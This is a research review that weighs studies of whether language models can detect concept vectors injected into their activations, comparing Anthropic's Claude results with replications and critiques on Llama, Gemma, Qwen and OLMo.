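Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different description. The model must not simply infer the state from words it has already written. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just from an increased tendency to say a word. For example, a model steered towards "love" might write "I am thinking about love" only because steering made "love" the most likely next word. Lindsey tests this last criterion indirectly, by first asking the model whether a concept has been injected.

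The experiment has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 100 other words. The result is the "bread" vector.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Add the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

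Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, included a yes and named the concept only after the yes. Lindsey tried 50 words, four strengths and layers throughout each model, with 50 trials for each combination. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had the highest success rates, about 20% of trials at their best settings. For Opus 4.1, these were a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and a strength of 2. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials.

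The 20% rate is the highest from many combinations, so luck may have raised it a little. But a reworded prompt gave 18% in another 50 trials. That prompt invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so the model could mention bread without reporting a detection.

Lindsey also checked whether the vectors make the model say yes to everything. The same injections did not make it say yes more often to 20 unrelated questions whose right answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

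### No successes in 400 trials

In 2026 an independent researcher tried to reproduce the result on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The researcher injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, the same relative depth as the best layer in Opus 4.1. The researcher tested five injection strengths from 5 to 18 and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination, and ran the model in 8-bit precision to save money.

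None of the 400 trials met all the criteria for success, and the 80 trials without an injection produced no false positives. With weak injections, the answers were coherent but showed no sign of the concept. With strong ones, the model reliably named the concept, but the text was nonsense. The researcher also tried more strengths around the point where the answers broke down, and three more layers (70, 90 and 100), without success.

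The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's post-training in models as large as Opus, probably the way it shapes the assistant's character. The researcher also listed the use of 8-bit numbers, the injection code and the choice of concepts as possible causes of the null result.

With no successes in 400 trials, the average success rate at the settings tried is unlikely to be above 0.75%, by the rule of three. Each combination of concept, strength and prompt had only 20 trials, so the limit for any single combination is much looser. These limits don't apply to layers the researcher didn't test.

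Two concepts is also a very small sample. If Llama can detect a share p of all concepts, it will miss both of two randomly chosen concepts with probability (1 − p)². Two failures therefore rule out only shares above 78%, with 95% confidence. In at least one open model, detection rates vary widely between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injection 97% of the time for "trees" and never for "monuments".

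The 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* lists in an appendix the 50 words used to get Anthropic's 20% figure, and neither "love" nor "all caps" is among them. "All caps" comes from a separate set of demonstrations for which Lindsey chose the prompts and injection strengths by hand.

### Other layers of the same model

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model and got positive results:

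| | The null result | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 821, including Anthropic's 50 |
| Layers | Mainly 84, also 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Strengths | 5 to 18 | 3 to 11, with main results for 7 to 10 |
| Injection trials | 400 in the main test | 26,272 in the main results |
| Incoherent answers | Count as failures | Left out |
| Answers yes | No successes under the full criteria | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer |
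| Answers yes and names the concept | No successes under the full criteria | 0.7% to 12.9%, depending on the layer |

The model is the same, so this disagreement must come from the settings, the method, the scoring or chance.

The choice of layer probably matters most. In Llama, Lederman and Mahowald found the highest rates of both detection and naming at the layer they call L30, the lowest rate of detection at L70, and the lowest rate of naming at L80. These labels seem to be layer numbers, but they could be percentages of the model's depth. Layer 84, where the null test started, is near their weakest layers either way, since it is between L80 and L90 by number and close to L70 by depth, at 67%. None of the other three layers in the null test is close to L30. The null researcher had a good reason to start two-thirds of the way through, since that worked in Claude, but relative depth was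 again a poor guide to the right layer.

A null result at such layers is not very surprising. If the true rate of naming was 0.7%, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, and none 6% of the time. If half of the answers were also incoherent and counted as failures, there would be no successes about 25% of the time. But at the best layer's rate of 12.9%, 400 failures in a row would be practically impossible.

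Injection strengths are harder to compare, because studies may scale their vectors differently. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best in Opus 4.1, while Lederman and Mahowald needed 7 to 10 in Llama and found that nearly all answers were incoherent at 11. In the null test, answers became incoherent at about 11 for "all caps" and earlier for "love", so the two scales may be similar. If so, the 240 of 400 trials at strengths 12, 15 and 18 had little chance of producing a coherent answer. The other 160 rule out only average rates above about 1.9%.

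The two studies also calculated their rates differently. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are coherent and 8 of those say yes. Lederman and Mahowald would report a detection rate of 20%, but a researcher who counts incoherent answers as failures would report 8%. The difference could be large, because Lederman and Mahowald kept injection strengths at which as few as 5% of the answers at some layer were coherent. They also told their judge to be lenient about names, and it would accept "cold" for "snow". The null test was closer to Anthropic's scoring in this respect.

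The lowest detection rates in Llama may consist entirely of false positives. Lederman and Mahowald saw none in 50 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 6%. A detection rate of 4.3% is within that range, but 31.7% is far above it.

The 8-bit precision is a less likely cause. It could blur a weak signal, but the injections clearly reached the model, since strong ones made it name the concept. Anyone with enough hardware could check by injecting "love" and "all caps" at layer 30 and layer 38 (30% of the depth), in both 8-bit and 16-bit precision, and applying the strict scoring. If the successes appear, the researcher who got the null result was looking in the wrong layers. Otherwise, the next step would be to test more of the 821 concepts.

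### Whether a yes means detection

The positive results in Llama could still come from a biased method, if the injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They subtracted the model's logit for "no" from its logit for "yes", so a negative gap means that "no" is more likely. Logits are the raw scores for possible next words that a model turns into probabilities. Without an injection, the gap on the detection question was −3.96, or about a 2% chance of "yes" if those are the only two answers.

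Their strongest injection at the first layer raised this gap by 3.19. After a correction for the model's usual preference for "no", this looked like 97% accuracy. But the same injection raised the gap by 3.22 on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. Hahami and colleagues conclude that a general push towards "yes" entirely explains the apparent detection in this model.

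This is strong evidence against the yes-or-no test in Llama 8B, but it doesn't carry over directly to Claude. Even after the strongest injection, Llama's average gap was about −0.8, so "no" remained the more likely answer, whereas Anthropic counted the answers Claude gave without correcting for its usual preference. The match between the two shifts is also surprisingly exact for such different questions, so it is worth confirming with independent code.

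The same small model did well on two tasks, and a push towards answering yes can't explain its success. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. Both abilities appeared only with injections in the early layers. Neither ability requires the model to represent the injection as a fact about itself, because an altered sentence may simply attract more attention. In the layer just after the injection, every attention head shifted its attention most strongly towards the altered sentence.

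Another independent researcher compared detection questions with factual ones in 14 open-weight models from five families. On average, injections shifted answers towards yes equally on both kinds of question, but individual models differed widely. In one small Qwen model the shift was 4.1 logits larger on detection questions than on factual ones, and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it was 2.8 logits smaller.

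The researcher found a simpler pattern across individual questions, in which injections tend to make the model less certain. They move it towards yes when it would normally give a confident no, and towards no when it would normally give a confident yes. A general bias towards yes would not cause the shift towards no.

This could explain why Anthropic's control showed no bias. Suppose an injection adds 6 logits to the gap on every question that the model would answer with no. A factual question that starts at −10 moves to −4, and the chance of a yes is still under 2%. A detection question that starts at −5 moves to +1, and the chance of a yes rises from 0.7% to 73%. Counting answers would show an effect only on the detection question, even though both shifts are the same size.

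But subtracting the factual shift from the detection shift can also be misleading. Suppose an injection halves every gap. A detection question that starts at −4 moves up by 2, and a factual question that starts at −10 moves up by 5, so the difference is −3. If the model also had a real detection signal worth 2 logits, the difference would be −1, which is still negative, so we would miss the signal. A fair comparison needs control questions that start from about the same gap as the detection question.

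Loss of certainty can raise the chance of a "yes" to about half at most. Macar and colleagues found an average detection rate of 66% in Gemma for the 242 concepts that worked best, so something else must contribute there.

The 14-model test also included questions about a specific concept, asked while either that concept or a very different one was injected. None of the models showed a significantly larger shift when the injected concept matched the one in the question. This counts against the idea that these models can identify the injected concept, but not against the weaker claim that they react to something unusual.

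### Stopping the injection before the question

An injection that continues while the model answers can push it directly towards certain words. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by steering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then switched the steering off and asked the model about it. The model could still use what it had computed and stored for the earlier tokens.

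When the prompt gave only a plain description of the experiment, the chance that the model answered yes was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Anthropic's paper. The chance of a yes rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without. Filler text of the same length had a much smaller effect. A team that used only the plain prompt would have reported a null result, even though the same model responds strongly to another prompt.

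The document had the opposite effect in Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, fell from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. In Qwen2.5-72B, where another team had reported no effect, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 55% accuracy without a document and 79% to 94% with one, whatever the document was about. The earlier null result seems to depend on the prompt, and a prompt that raises accuracy in one model may lower it in another.

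The controls leave some doubt about what a "yes" means. Answer probabilities barely changed for questions with obvious answers, but those probabilities were near 0% or 100%, where even a large shift in logits can have little effect. For questions that the model often gets wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", the probabilities changed by up to 26 percentage points, and with several of the prompts they changed more than the probability for the detection question did.

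The model's ability to identify the concept is better evidence against a general push towards answering yes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked it to pick the injected concept's number from a shuffled list of nine. With the informative document, the choice carried 1.05 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 3.17. An impulse to say "death" wouldn't by itself produce the right number. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that the injected information may persist in the model and affect the choice without the model recognizing it as an injection, a limit that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept.

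### A bias that depends on the prompt

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Anthropic's test for a general bias towards answering yes and found little sign of one. Llama normally answered no to 19 of the control questions, and under steering it answered yes more than 1% of the time to only one of them, which was about snakes' eyelids.

The results were less reassuring when the control questions resembled the detection prompt. For Qwen3-235B, the other model in the study, these questions described similar experiments but were about things that could not be true. At a layer and strength where detection seemed strongest, the steered model said 29% of the time that it could feel hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, a steered model said yes as often when asked about injections into another model as when asked about itself.

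Detection rates at the best layers were still higher than any of these, so the bias doesn't fully explain them. Lederman and Mahowald had originally argued that the gap between questions about the model itself and questions about another model showed that the model had direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this argument after further tests. The question about another model came in a much longer prompt, and when they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, the rate of yes answers fell to a similar level. Prompt length, which they had overlooked, therefore accounted for much of the gap.

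Lederman and Mahowald also conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and that continued steering then leads them to name the concept. When Qwen answered yes but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injection was. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. In Qwen, switching off the steering before the answer left detection nearly unchanged but made the model mention the right concept much less often at later layers. Whether Anthropic's finding transfers to these models therefore depends on whether the claim is that a model detects an injection or that it identifies the concept.

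### A circuit and a training stage

Macar and colleagues, with Lindsey as an adviser, looked for the mechanism in Gemma. They first tested whether some concept vectors merely happen to point in a direction that means "yes". They found the direction that best distinguished the average detectable concept from the average undetectable one, then replaced detectable concepts' values along it with those of undetectable ones. Detection fell from 66% to 39%. Replacing everything except that direction reduced detection to 44%. They also tested pairs of exactly opposite vectors. For 23% of the pairs built from two detectable concepts, both vectors produced detection, which a single "yes" direction could not explain.

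Macar and colleagues traced much of the effect to what they call gate features. These are most active when there is no injection, and they promote the default answer, "no". An injection activates many other features, which suppress the gate features and so weaken that answer. When they reset the most important gate features to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

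This is good evidence for a mechanism, but it doesn't show what the mechanism is for. A default "no" that weakens under any strong disturbance resembles the loss of certainty found in the 14-model test. Many of the gates correspond to text just before or within negative answers, which suggests they may also suppress "yes" answers to other questions. Resetting the same gates while the model answers factual questions that start from a similar gap would test this. If the gap changes by the same amount, the circuit isn't specific to injections.

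Macar and colleagues also tested which stage of training produces the effect, using OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage. After pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the model reported injections at high rates whether or not there were any. It first reported them more often when a concept had been injected than when none had after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

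They then trained the fine-tuned version further in several ways. The score is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points:

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of answers | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The comparison between preferred and rejected answers therefore seems to matter, not just the text of the preferred answers. But the scores are modest and come from one layer and one injection strength.

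In Gemma, the post-trained model seems to differ from the base model mainly in giving fewer false positives. The base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. The post-trained model reported an injection in about 39% of trials with one and never reported one in trials without. Post-training may have taught the model to answer "no" by default, an answer that an injection can disrupt. That would be consistent with either a real ability to detect anomalies or a loss of certainty.

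Post-training can also hide the effect. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

### Weighing the four explanations

The best explanation for the null result in Llama 405B is that the researcher searched too little. The test covered only two concepts and no layer near the one where Lederman and Mahowald found the strongest effect, and more than half of the trials may have used injection strengths that were too high. Anyone can test this explanation on the same model.

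Differences in method probably contributed. Strict scoring and the inclusion of incoherent answers would lower an already low rate, and rounding could have weakened the effect further. But the strict scoring followed Anthropic's, so some of the gap between the two Llama studies may come from generous scoring in the positive one.

Differences between Claude and Llama may explain why Claude does better, if it does, but they can't explain why two studies of Llama disagree. The OLMo results support the suspicion, held by the researcher who got the null result, that post-training matters. They give less support to the idea that detection requires something unique to Anthropic, because DPO was enough in OLMo and Meta also used DPO to train Llama 3.1. Nobody yet knows how large the gap between Claude and Llama is, because the reported rates were measured differently. Anthropic's 20% for Claude is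 a strict rate at the best settings, while the 12.9% for Llama comes from a lenient judge, leaves out incoherent answers and averages over four injection strengths.

The detection results are very unlikely to be a fluke, since several teams have found that Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama answer yes more often with an injection than without one. A biased method remains a serious possibility, and seems to account for the yes-or-no results in Llama 8B and some of those in Qwen3-235B, where similar control questions also got many false yeses. Bias doesn't easily explain how a model can locate an injection or choose the right concept from a list after the steering has stopped. For the open models, the most defensible reading is that injections leave traces that can affect their answers, and that the models often answer yes when they have recognized less than that answer implies.

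### What only Anthropic can test

None of this shows how much of the effect in Claude is a bias. Only Anthropic can run the following tests, or let others run them:

| Test on Claude Opus 4.1 | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Run the null researcher's pipeline, with the same two concepts, judge and precision | If it finds nothing in Claude either, the null in Llama says little about Llama |
| Ask the close control questions, about another model or about feeling hands | If these get as many yeses as the detection question, the prompt creates the bias |
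| Compare logits on detection questions and on control questions that start from the same gap | If both shift equally, the injection only makes Claude less certain |
| Stop the injection before the question | If detection disappears, it depended on a direct push during the answer |
| Ask about one concept while injecting another | If Claude says yes just as often, it does not recognize the concept |
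| Compare versions from before and after preference training | If detection appears at this stage, as in OLMo, the cause is probably not unique to Claude |

The close control questions would be a good first test, because Anthropic already has the vectors and needs only new prompts. If Claude also claims to have hands under the same injections, the 20% figure will need a correction before anyone can say whether another model falls short of it.
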